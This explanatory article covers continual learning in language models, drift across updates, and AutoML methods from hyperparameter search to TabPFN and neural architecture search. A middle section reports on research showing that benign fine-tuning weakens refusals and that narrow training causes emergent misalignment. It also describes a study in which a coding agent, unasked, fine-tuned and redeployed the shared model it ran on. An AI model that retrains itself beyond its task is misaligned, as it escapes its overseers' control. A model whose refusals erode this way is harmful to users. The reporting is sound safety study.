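Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and results on large models are scarce. When Fan and colleagues ran sessions with a 27-billion-weight model, the edits never accumulated. Cursor's Composer is probably the closest thing to a demonstration at scale. It fits the theory because its frequent updates use reinforcement learning on the model's own recent outputs, but Cursor reported gains only in coding.

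### Models designed to keep learning

An ordinary language model's weights stay fixed while its context changes constantly. Google's *Nested Learning*, which Behrouz and Mirrokni introduced in 2025, adds intermediate update speeds. Hope, a model built on the idea, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates. For instance, one block might update every hundred fragments, another every ten thousand and a third every million. A burst of new material can overwrite the fast blocks but has little effect on the slow ones, which keep whatever recurs over a long period.

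Hope also controls part of its own learning. *VisionHOPE* (2026), a version for images, has five memories that update while the model reads its input. Each memory uses its current contents to transform the target it learns towards, whereas in a simpler design all five would learn towards the same target. One of the five also sets the learning rate. Of the six decisions, the model makes some of the choices about data and method, many times within a single input, but it follows rules that earlier training has fixed.

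The experiments in *Nested Learning* (2025) include finding items hidden in long texts and answering questions about medical records and scientific papers. These are reasonable first tests of memory, but they are much shorter than a year of use. The name "nested learning" is also used for systems that do not retrain anything, such as the agent in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026), whose "nested" memory consists of two stores of past prompts and responses.

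### Drift that no single test detects

Even a good remedy leaves small losses, which compound over repeated updates. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on some old skill, and each update preserves 99.5% of that accuracy. After fifty updates, $0.995^{50}$, or about 78%, of the original accuracy remains, so the model answers about 62% of the questions correctly.

| Update | Accuracy | Change from previous version | Change from original |
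|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | −0.4 points | −0.4 points |
| 10 | 76.1% | −0.4 points | −3.9 points |
| 25 | 70.6% | −0.4 points | −9.4 points |
| 50 | 62.3% | −0.3 points | −17.7 points |

On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points, about three times the loss from one update. If the system releases every version that isn't measurably worse than the one before, it will release nearly all fifty.

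Giving both versions the same questions helps less than it might in detecting small losses, because updates turn many right answers wrong and many wrong answers right. After one round of medical training, Cho and colleagues' model lost correct answers on 3.56% of the questions in four unrelated tests and gained them on 3.61%, so its average score barely changed. On 1,000 questions, that would be about 36 answers lost and 36 gained, which gives the difference a standard error of $\sqrt{72}/1000$, or 0.85 percentage points, so a loss of 0.4 points would still be undetectable.

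The solution is to also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the original model. Even if the two scores are treated as independent, a gap of 2.9 points is enough to raise the alarm, and the expected drop from the original passes that at the eighth update. This comparison takes little extra work, because the original's answers need to be collected only once. The comparison with the previous version is still needed, because a model that has gained ten points since the start and then loses five in one bad update still scores five points above the original.

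### When fine-tuning changes a model's values

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests, and tests of skill can miss this loss. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on 1,600 examples of general or coding instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%. When asked for help robbing a bank, one version began listing the steps.

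In the runs that weakened refusal, compliance typically rose by 22 points, with 9 of those points appearing within the first 200 training examples. A self-updating model that trained on a few hundred user requests a night could lose a good part of its refusals within a week.

The kind of data made a large difference. Training on maths problems or medical exam questions left refusals nearly intact in almost every model that Cao and colleagues tested. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial harm from the same set of maths problems in two models, including Llama-3.1-8B. A developer therefore can't assume maths data is safe without checking.

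Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's hidden states, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it separated the two kinds as well as before in every version. Just before the answer began, however, the hidden states for harmful requests had drifted towards the harmless side. The models still represented that a request was harmful, but this information had less influence on what they did. This suggests that a repair should target the link between recognising harm and refusing, though a classifier shows only what information is present, not how the model uses it.

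Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes the effect to a pattern of activity in the model that exists before fine-tuning and represents a kind of character. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without this fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

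That is strong evidence for a mechanism in the models tested, but researchers still disagree more generally about why narrow data has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which also reports that flawed code and bad advice produce different kinds of misbehaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to remove it at once, but much of the apparent improvement came from a difference in response length.

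An agent can also cause such a change without anyone asking it to train. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, a coding agent had to fix an app that was mistranslating requests into an invented query language. The same open model powered both the agent and the app. The agent traced the errors to the model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which also replaced the model that later copies of the agent would run on. Nobody had mentioned training, but the agent had access to the tools and the weights. Agents were less likely to do this when the app's code offered a clear fix. Irregular also showed that such an update could remove a learned refusal from every service that shared the model. A test of query translation alone would have missed this, so the fixed set of tests should also include harmful requests.

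### Does a general system need to keep learning?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a main reason language models can't yet replace most office workers. A new employee becomes useful over months of correction and practice, while a model starts each session with the same abilities. Behrouz and Mirrokni take a similar view, and Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues call continual learning a problem the field must solve to build the next generation of models. But Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that the lack of continual learning may not prove to be a barrier, because broad training and long contexts could largely make up for it.

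For facts, the second view looks right. After Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues taught a model about the natural disasters of 2025, it answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 91% for the original model when it could read the relevant article.

Skills are harder to put into a prompt. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one 8-billion-weight model that learned tool use, then financial questions, then biology. A method that rewrote the prompt gained almost 40 points on finance but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. Only self-distillation, which changes the weights, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. But in tasks where an agent's own actions changed its surroundings, both a written playbook and fine-tuning beat the unmodified model.

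Frontier models with notes and long contexts still learn rather poorly from experience. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), where each level of a professional task builds on the ones before, the best system cleared 47.7% of levels. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Learning Bench* that agents often failed to reuse what they had learned, and that keeping the history in the context worked better than dedicated memory systems. These results show the limits of learning without weight updates, but not that updating the weights would work better.

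There is better evidence for periodic retraining. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 1 to 8 billion weights on web pages collected after the models' original training. Five of them improved on questions about recent news, and average accuracy on 13 general tests stayed within one point for all six. Much of the new material came from pages that earlier crawls had visited, so it worked as replay. Most of the benefit came in the first third of training, which suggests short, regular runs would be enough.

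A model still forgets when a developer retrains it. On true-or-false questions about older events, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by only 0.3 points, but 8.5% of its answers went from right to wrong and 8.2% went from wrong to right. Some of these changes were probably lucky guesses, since guessing gets about half of such questions right. A developer who updates a model four times a year has more time to test each update than a system that updates itself every night, and takes longer to reach fifty updates, but needs the same fixed reference.

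## How does AutoML choose hyperparameters?

In most of the systems described so far, people chose the training method, including the learning rate and the length of the run. SEAL's puzzle experiment was a partial exception, because a language model picked a few settings from a form. AutoML programs made such choices long before language models could. They try settings, measure the results and use those to decide what to try next, which doesn't require understanding the task.

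### A search wrapped around training

Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will close their accounts, and has a table of 10,000 past customers with their ages, balances and so on. A common method for such tables is *gradient-boosted trees*. A decision tree sorts customers by yes-or-no questions about the columns. Boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each trained to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. Before training, someone has to choose the number of trees, their depth (the maximum number of questions in a row) and the learning rate, which here scales each tree's contribution.

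Choosing these settings well involves two optimisations, one inside the other:

$$\lambda^{*}=\arg\min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(w^{*}(\lambda)\big),\qquad w^{*}(\lambda)=\arg\min_{w}\; L_{\text{train}}(w,\lambda)$$

The inner optimisation is ordinary training, which finds the best weights $w$ for fixed hyperparameters $\lambda$. The outer optimisation looks for the hyperparameters whose trained model has the lowest loss on *validation data*, which are rows kept out of training. If the program compared models by training loss instead, it would always choose the deepest trees. $\Lambda$ is the *search space*, the set of settings that people allow the program to consider.

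Gradient descent rarely works for the outer problem. Evaluating a single $\lambda$ takes a full training run, and many settings are whole numbers or categories, which have no gradient.

The bank may also not know whether boosted trees are the right algorithm. Auto-WEKA, the program from 2013, treated that choice as one more setting. Its developers called the result the *combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation* problem, or CASH:

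$$A^{*},\lambda^{*}=\arg\min_{A^{(j)}\in\mathcal{A},\;\lambda\in\Lambda^{(j)}}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\,D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the list of algorithms, and each algorithm $A^{(j)}$ has its own space of settings $\Lambda^{(j)}$. The sum represents *cross-validation*, in which the program splits the table into $K$ parts, trains on all but one, measures the loss on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. With eight parts, testing one combination takes eight training runs.

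### Grid search and random search

The oldest method is *grid search*. Someone lists a few values for each setting, and the program tries every combination. With five values per setting, three settings make 125 combinations and six make 15,625.

*Random search* draws each combination at random from the allowed ranges. If a trial has a 5% chance of landing among the best 5% of settings, the chance that at least one of 60 trials does so is

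$$1-0.95^{60}\approx 0.954$$

This holds whether there are three settings or thirty. Random search also wastes fewer runs on settings that hardly matter. If only the learning rate affects the result, a five-by-five grid tests just five learning rates in 25 runs, while random search tests 25 different ones.

The guarantee is limited, though, because even the best 5% of a badly chosen search space may be poor. A 95% chance of finding a setting in the best 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Random search also doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

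### Learning from earlier trials

*Bayesian optimisation* uses the results of past trials to predict how well untried settings would do. It needs a *surrogate model*, a statistical model that estimates the validation error with little compute, and an *acquisition function*, a formula that scores how useful each possible trial would be.

Suppose the bank has tried one learning rate, 0.1, and got an error of 10%. A common surrogate, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar errors. Before the trial, it predicted an error of $m=12\%$ everywhere, with a standard deviation of $s_0=2$ points. If the errors at a new setting and at 0.1 have correlation $\rho$, the updated prediction $\mu$ and its standard deviation $s$ are

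$$\mu=m+\rho\,(10-m),\qquad s=s_0\sqrt{1-\rho^{2}}$$

A popular acquisition function is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best error so far, counting a worse result as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}=(y_{\text{best}}-\mu)\,\Phi(z)+s\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{y_{\text{best}}-\mu}{s}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve, and $y_{\text{best}}$ is 10. For three candidates, this gives:

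| Learning rate | Correlation with the trial at 0.1 | Predicted error | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.9 | 10.2% | 0.87 points | 0.26 points |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 11.0% | 1.73 points | 0.30 points |
| 0.001 | 0 | 12.0% | 2.00 points | 0.17 points |

The program tries a rate of 0.03 next. Its predicted error is higher than that of 0.06, but the prediction is less certain, so a large gain is more likely. The prediction for 0.001 is even less certain, but the predicted error is too high. After the trial, the program adds the result to the surrogate and repeats the calculation.

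The *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE), which James Bergstra and colleagues introduced in 2011, divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It then estimates how often each setting occurs in each group, instead of predicting the setting's error. Suppose that after 40 trials, six of the best ten used a learning rate between 0.02 and 0.05, but only six of the other 30 did. That range is three times as common among the good trials (60% against 20%), so TPE favours it. The method handles categorical settings well. It also works well with settings that exist only when another has a certain value, as in CASH, where tree depth doesn't apply if the algorithm is a neural network.

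*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a cloud of candidates and moves it. In each round, it draws a batch of settings from a normal distribution:

$$\lambda_i = c+\sigma\,\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,C)$$

CMA-ES draws a batch of candidate settings from a normal distribution with centre $c$, step size $\sigma$ and shape $C$. It evaluates them all, moves $c$ towards the best ones, and adjusts $\sigma$ and $C$. Adjusting the shape helps when settings depend on each other. With boosted trees, for example, halving the learning rate usually means about twice as many trees are needed, so good combinations lie along a diagonal, and the distribution stretches along it. The whole batch can run in parallel. But the method needs many trials, because $C$ contains 55 separate numbers for ten settings. It also suits continuous settings better than categories.

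The choice between these methods seems to matter less than their differences suggest. Zöller and Huber compared six optimisation programs on 137 classification tasks, with 325 trials each, as described in *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022). Hyperopt, which offers TPE, did best, but the absolute differences in performance were small.

### Stopping bad runs early

All of these methods train every candidate to the end, although a hopeless run often looks hopeless early on. *Successive halving* gives many settings a little training, drops the worst and trains the survivors for longer. Despite its name, it often drops two thirds each time. Here it starts with 81 settings, where a full training run takes 81 units:

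| Stage | Settings | Units for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units, compared with $81\times81=6{,}561$ for training every setting fully. If the program saves each model and resumes training from where it stopped, the total drops to 297.

Successive halving can drop a setting that improves slowly, such as a low learning rate, which often looks poor after one unit and best after 81. *Hyperband* reduces this risk by running successive halving several times with different starting points. In the same example, the first run would start 81 settings at 1 unit each, and later runs would start 34 at 3 units, 15 at 9 and 8 at 27. A final run would train 5 settings fully, with no early elimination. Together, the runs take about 1,900 units, more than four times as many as a single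 round of successive halving, but less than a third of what training all 81 settings fully would take.

*Population-based training*, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes the settings during a run. Suppose 20 copies of a network train side by side with different settings. At intervals, the program replaces the worst four with copies of the best four, multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. This produces both a trained network and a schedule for its settings, such as a learning rate that falls over time. However, the method favors short-term gains. For example, lowering the learning rate usually reduces the error straight away, so the program may lower it too soon and lose a larger gain later.

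### How complete systems work

A full AutoML system also has to fill in missing values, convert categories to numbers and combine models. In one survey of 307 practitioners, 69% had at least partly adopted automated model selection and tuning, according to Gijsbers and colleagues.

Auto-sklearn, which Matthias Feurer and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds two ideas to Bayesian optimisation. First, it measures simple properties of the new table, such as its size and the balance of its classes, and starts the search with settings that worked on similar tables. Second, it keeps the models that the search would otherwise discard and combines them in an *ensemble*, which averages their predictions. It builds the ensemble greedily, repeatedly adding whichever model most improves the validation score, and a model that it picks three times gets triple weight.

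Averaging helps because models make different mistakes. If $K$ models each have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\sigma^{2}\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With ten models and a correlation of 0.6, that is 36% less than for one model.

AutoGluon, an open-source system that began at Amazon, skips the search. Gijsbers and colleagues explain that it trains a predetermined set of models instead. A second layer of models then trains on the original columns and the first layer's predictions, and a greedy ensemble combines the results. AutoGluon 1.5 came with lists of models already tuned on other people's data to perform well across a wide range of datasets.

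AutoGluon's newest release relies mostly on pretrained models. *Version 1.6.0* reports results on 51 datasets using the Elo scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons for every one lost. The recommended configuration for machines with a GPU scored 1,745 after 137 seconds of training. Version 1.5 scored 1,638 after about an hour. RealMLP, a well-regarded neural network, scored 1,480 with tuning and ensembling that took almost nine hours.

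### What tuning gains

The 51 datasets come from TabArena, a public leaderboard for models that make predictions from tables of data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (*TabArena*, 2025) picked them by hand from 1,053 candidates, most of which were duplicates, unrealistic or otherwise unsuitable. For most algorithms, they tested the default settings and 200 random combinations of settings, using eight-fold cross-validation. They trained about 25 million models in the first round.

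*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the full standings from late October 2026. A random forest (an average of many independent trees) with default settings scores 1,000 by definition.

| Model | Default settings | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,138 | 1,173 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,184 | 1,368 | 1,411 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,361 | 1,389 | 1,400 |
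| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,220 | 1,406 | 1,476 |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | – | – |

Tuned LightGBM would beat LightGBM with default settings about 74% of the time. For CatBoost, the figure is only 54% because its defaults are already good. The value of tuning therefore depends heavily on how well the developers chose the defaults.

Elo measures how often a method wins, but not by how much. Cheng and colleagues also list how far each method's error would have to fall, on average, to match the best method on each dataset. For LightGBM, tuning and ensembling reduce this gap from 21.3% to 17.1%, a modest gain for 200 times the work. TabPFN-3.5's gap is 7.6% without tuning.

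### Pretrained models that skip the search

TabPFN is a neural network that predicts from a table without training on it. It reads the labelled rows as context, much as a chatbot reads a conversation, and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass, without changing its weights.

Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains how such networks learn to do this. A program generates millions of artificial tables. For each one, it draws a random network of causes, in which every quantity is a noisy random function of others, and uses some of the quantities as columns and one as the label. Training minimises

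$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\theta(y^{*}\mid x^{*},D)\big]$$

where $D$ is a table's labelled rows, $x^{*}$ is a new row, $y^{*}$ is its true label and $q_\theta$ is the network's predicted probability. This is the spam filter's loss, averaged over tables. To keep it low on tables that it has never seen, the network must infer from the labelled rows what kind of pattern produced them, which tuning does by trial and error.

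The top 12 entries on TabArena in mid-November 2026 all used default settings, according to *Seldon TFM family*. Prior Labs reported in September that its newest model, TabPFN-3.5, led the leaderboard, but by late October two rivals, Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, had passed it. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model scores 130 Elo points higher than AutoGluon 1.6's recommended configuration and takes a fifth of the time. TabArena's tuned models used random search. A better search method might raise their scores, but the best tuned model in the table is nearly 400 points below TabPFN-3.5.

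People's choices still matter, but they now make them once, before the model processes any real table. Cheng and colleagues improved an existing pretrained model by changing the artificial tables and the part of the network that first reads the columns and rows. On problems that require predicting a number, the two changes together gained 336 Elo points, and in a separate test the new tables alone gained 228. Pretraining the full model took roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, but later users don't have to repeat it.

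These models are weaker on very large tables and on *grouped* data, where the model must predict for a hospital or country that is absent from its examples. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested earlier versions on 142 datasets, and at least one pretrained model matched or beat the best conventional method on 70% of them. Tuned trees and neural networks stayed ahead on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows, the only two properties that significantly hurt the pretrained models in a statistical analysis. Several of the researchers also develop TabPFN, so they had little incentive to find such weaknesses.

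TabPFN-3.5 accepts a million rows, whereas the first version accepted a thousand. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, it matches the best methods on grouped data, but *TabPFN-3.5* reports that tuned neural networks still perform best on large tables. Beyond 128,000 rows, doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the computing time. The licence for the free weights excludes commercial use, so a bank would need a paid licence.

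| Decision | Auto-sklearn | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | The user starts a search | The user asks for predictions; no training run takes place |
| What goal | The user picks the column to predict and the measure of error | The user picks the column to predict |
| What data | The user supplies the table | The user supplies the table |
| What method | The program chooses algorithms and settings from a list that people wrote | Prior Labs fixed it in pretraining |
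| How to check the result | The program compares models on validation data | The user, on held-out rows |
| Whether to release it | The user | The user |

### When tuning overfits the validation data

A search that tries many settings and keeps the one with the best score partly selects for luck. Suppose the bank tests 100 settings on 1,000 validation rows, and every setting has a true accuracy of 90%. Each measured score has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best score would on average be 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winning setting would appear to be 92.4% accurate.

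If all the settings are equally good, only the reported score is wrong. But if one of the 100 has a true accuracy of 91%, it would be chosen only about 8% of the time, because at least one of the 99 others usually scores higher by luck. In practice, models tend to make errors on the same rows, which makes the comparison fairer than this, but a longer search still creates more opportunities for a lucky score. Eventually the search can choose a setting that does worse on new data than one it found earlier, which researchers call *overtuning*.

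Ensembles can also overfit to validation data. Erickson and colleagues combined all the models on their leaderboard and found that the strongest ones didn't always get the largest weights. They suggest that the greedy procedure used to choose the weights favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

More validation helps. On datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, *Beyond IID* used five rounds of five-part cross-validation, which consistently gave better test results than one round of eight-part cross-validation. An unbiased final score also requires a third set of rows that the search never uses. Any system that tries many changes to itself and keeps the best needs the same protection, which Fan and colleagues' final check partly provided.

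### From small models to large ones

The bank can afford 200 training runs, but no developer can afford that many for a frontier language model. Developers therefore tune small models and apply the settings to the large one, but even the best settings for a small model can work badly on a large one.

A learning rate that works well for a small model could make a larger one unstable. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the signals from all the units in the layer before, and the optimisers that train language models change every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. If the signals have a size of about 1 and the weight changes all push the sum in the same direction, one step changes it by about $n\eta$, where $n$ is the number of incoming signals. With $\eta=0.001$, that is about 0.26 in a layer 256 units wide and 4.1 in one 4,096 units wide.

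In this simple case, dividing the learning rate by 16 solves the problem. In 2022, Greg Yang and colleagues worked out such rules for every part of a network. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. Their rules don't cover every setting. Those that prevent memorisation, for example, depend on how much data there is for each weight, so researchers can't use a small model trained on plenty of text to find out how much of this protection a large model needs.

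## How does AutoML design neural networks?

*Neural architecture search* (NAS) is the part of AutoML that chooses a network's architecture, meaning its operations and the connections between them. Like tuning a hyperparameter such as the learning rate, NAS adds an outer search to training, but it has far more options to consider and each trial takes more computation. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides the problem into a search space of allowed networks, a strategy for choosing which ones to try, and a method of estimating how good each one is.

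### The search space

Much of the early research used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Networks for images rely mostly on *convolutions*, which slide a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture, and on *pooling*, which replaces each small patch with its largest or average value.

Suppose a toy network has an input, one intermediate result and an output, with a connection between each pair. Each of the three connections performs one of five operations: a small convolution, a large convolution, pooling, passing the data on unchanged, or passing nothing on. The search space contains $5^3 = 125$ networks, few enough to train them all.

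Real networks have dozens of layers, so the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for a small building block, called a *cell*, on a small data set and then transferred it to a larger one. People decide how many copies of the cell to stack and how to join them. In one popular design, even a single cell has 14 connections with eight options each, which gives $8^{14}$, or about 4 trillion, combinations. Networks of this design use two kinds of cell, so the whole search space has about $10^{25}$ combinations.

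### A controller and an evolving population

Modern architecture search began at Google in 2016. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network, the controller, to write descriptions of other networks. For each layer, the controller chose a filter height, a filter width, the number of filters and which earlier layers to connect. A program then built the network, trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward was based on that accuracy, and the controller's weights $\theta_c$ moved in the direction

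$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta_c}\log P(a_t\mid a_{t-1},\dots,a_1;\theta_c)$$

Here $m$ is the number of networks in a batch, $a_1$ to $a_T$ are the choices that define one network, $R_k$ is the reward for the $k$-th network and $b$ is a running average of earlier results. As in reinforcement learning for language models, choices that lead to above-average rewards become more likely.

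The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says it took two weeks, which is about 21 GPU-hours per network. The best network got 4.47% of the test images wrong, compared with 3.74% for a leading human design of a similar kind. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error to 3.65%. The paper's abstract gives this figure, so the headline result includes a change people made after the search. People had also decided where the pooling layers went, and they tuned the best network's training settings with a small grid search.

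An evolutionary search can design networks without a controller. In the toy space, a program might train 20 random networks, draw five at random, copy the best of the five and change one operation in the copy. There are 12 possible changes, since each of the three connections could switch to any of four other operations. The program trains the new network, adds it to the population, removes an old one and draws five again.

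*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018) uses an evolutionary search that removes the oldest network from the population rather than the worst, so even a good network is eventually removed. Otherwise, a mediocre network that happened to train well once would stay in the population indefinitely. With ageing, its design survives only if its descendants also score well when the program trains them. In the paper's experiments, evolution found good networks faster than reinforcement learning or random search did, especially early on.

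### Estimating quality without full training

Both methods required a lot of computation because they trained thousands of networks and discarded the weights. Stopping the training early takes less computation but can give a misleading ranking of the networks. Li and Talwalkar trained four networks from separate searches and compared them after 100 and 600 passes over the data. The network that ranked first after 100 passes was last after 600, and the one that finished first had been third.

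A surrogate model can also predict a network's score from its diagram, as in Bayesian optimisation. In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts*, Babkin and Bakhteev (2026) train a neural network as the surrogate, using the results of architectures they have already tested.

The biggest saving came from *weight sharing*. In the toy space, a program builds one large network with all five operations on each of the three connections. It then trains 15 operations, instead of the 375 it would train if it handled the 125 networks separately. Each of the 125 is a route through the large network. To score one, the program switches off everything outside its route and tests what remains.

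*Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) combined this idea with a controller in a method called ENAS. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights on routes that the controller picks and training the controller on the accuracy of those routes. The search took less than 16 hours on one GPU and produced a network with an error of 2.89%. Pham and colleagues report that the method cut GPU-hours more than a thousandfold.

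But scores measured with shared weights may rank the networks wrongly. In the toy case, each operation belongs to 25 networks, so its weights are a compromise among them. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) lists this as a major limitation, because no single architecture can reach its best performance with shared weights. Researchers usually retrain the winner from scratch, but this doesn't recover a better network that scored poorly with shared weights.

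### DARTS: gradient descent on the diagram

Gradient descent can't choose directly between a convolution and pooling, because there is nothing halfway between them. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, created a halfway point by having each connection perform all the operations at once and mix the results:

$$\bar{o}(x)=\sum_{o} p_o\,o(x),\qquad p_o=\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}$$

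Each operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha_o$, and the formula on the right, called a *softmax*, turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. The toy network would have 15 of them. They all start at zero, so every operation begins with a 20% share. The gradient for one of them is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o}=p_o\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \bar{o}}\,\big(o(x)-\bar{o}(x)\big)$$

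Suppose the five operations on a connection output 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Each has a share of 0.2, so the mixture outputs 0.3. Suppose also that a higher output would reduce the loss, with $\partial L/\partial\bar{o}=-1$. The gradient for the operation that outputs 1.0 is $0.2\times(-1)\times(1.0-0.3)=-0.14$, so a gradient step raises its share. The gradient for the operation that outputs 0 is +0.06, so the step lowers its share.

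DARTS has to train the shares and the ordinary weights $w$ together. It does so by alternating two updates:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\alpha-\eta_\alpha\nabla_\alpha L_{\text{val}}\big(w-\xi\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\,\alpha\big)$$

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta_w\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$$

The first update should use the best weights for the current $\alpha$, but finding them would take a full training run. DARTS approximates them with a single training step of size $\xi$. As in hyperparameter tuning, the two losses are computed on separate data. When Liu and colleagues trained the shares and the weights together on all the images, the final network had an error of 4.16%, higher than with random search.

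At the end of the search, DARTS keeps only the strongest operations and connections and trains the resulting network from scratch. Liu and colleagues compared the main strategies on CIFAR-10, where a GPU-day is one GPU running for a day:

| Method | Search strategy | Search cost | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | Controller | 2,000 GPU-days | 2.65% |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 3,150 GPU-days | 2.55% |
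| ENAS | Controller with shared weights | 0.5 GPU-days | 2.89% |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 4 GPU-days | 2.76% |
| Random search | Best of 24 random networks | 4 GPU-days | 3.29% |

### How much does the search contribute?

Li and Talwalkar suspected that 24 networks was too small a sample for random search. They kept DARTS's search space and weight sharing but chose networks at random instead of using gradient steps. For each batch of training data, the program picked a different random network and updated the shared weights. It then used those weights to score thousands of random networks. The selected network had an average error of 2.85%, compared with 2.78% when they reran DARTS with about the same amount of computation. On Penn Treebank, a standard test of language modelling, random search did slightly better than DARTS.

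That result was partly good luck. Five more runs on CIFAR-10 brought the average to 2.92%, slightly worse than DARTS, and a second run on Penn Treebank also did worse than DARTS. But DARTS's lead of 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 is small for a much more complicated method. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent NAS papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

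In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) tested eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method on each dataset, they compared eight networks the method had found with eight drawn at random from the same search space, and trained both groups the same way. The random networks did better on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the largest gain from searching was 0.69 percentage points, while adding modern training tricks, such as hiding part of each image, raised the accuracy of random networks by more than 3 points.

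They also trained 214 random networks from DARTS's search space. The accuracies averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and even the worst network reached 96.18%. DARTS's published accuracy of 97.24% (an error of 2.76%) is less than one standard deviation above that average. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, nearly one random network in five would do at least as well. Replacing the list of operations with a deliberately poor one lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. The human-designed wiring and stacking of the cells seem to have mattered more than anything the search chose.

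### Benchmarks and better comparisons

These experiments show that the search spaces were too narrow to compare search strategies well, not that searching is useless. If almost every network scores 97%, no strategy can gain much. In a less restricted space of language-model designs, Zoph and Le's controller had found clearly better networks than random search did.

Researchers have built benchmarks of precomputed results so that search strategies can be compared fairly. In 2019, Chris Ying and colleagues trained all 423,624 distinct networks in one small search space on CIFAR-10, several times each, and published the results as NAS-Bench-101. A search algorithm can look up a network's accuracy instead of training the network, so a researcher can repeat an experiment hundreds of times on a laptop. On this benchmark, evolutionary search and some forms of Bayesian optimisation matched random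 search's final result in about a fifth of the time, and then kept improving.

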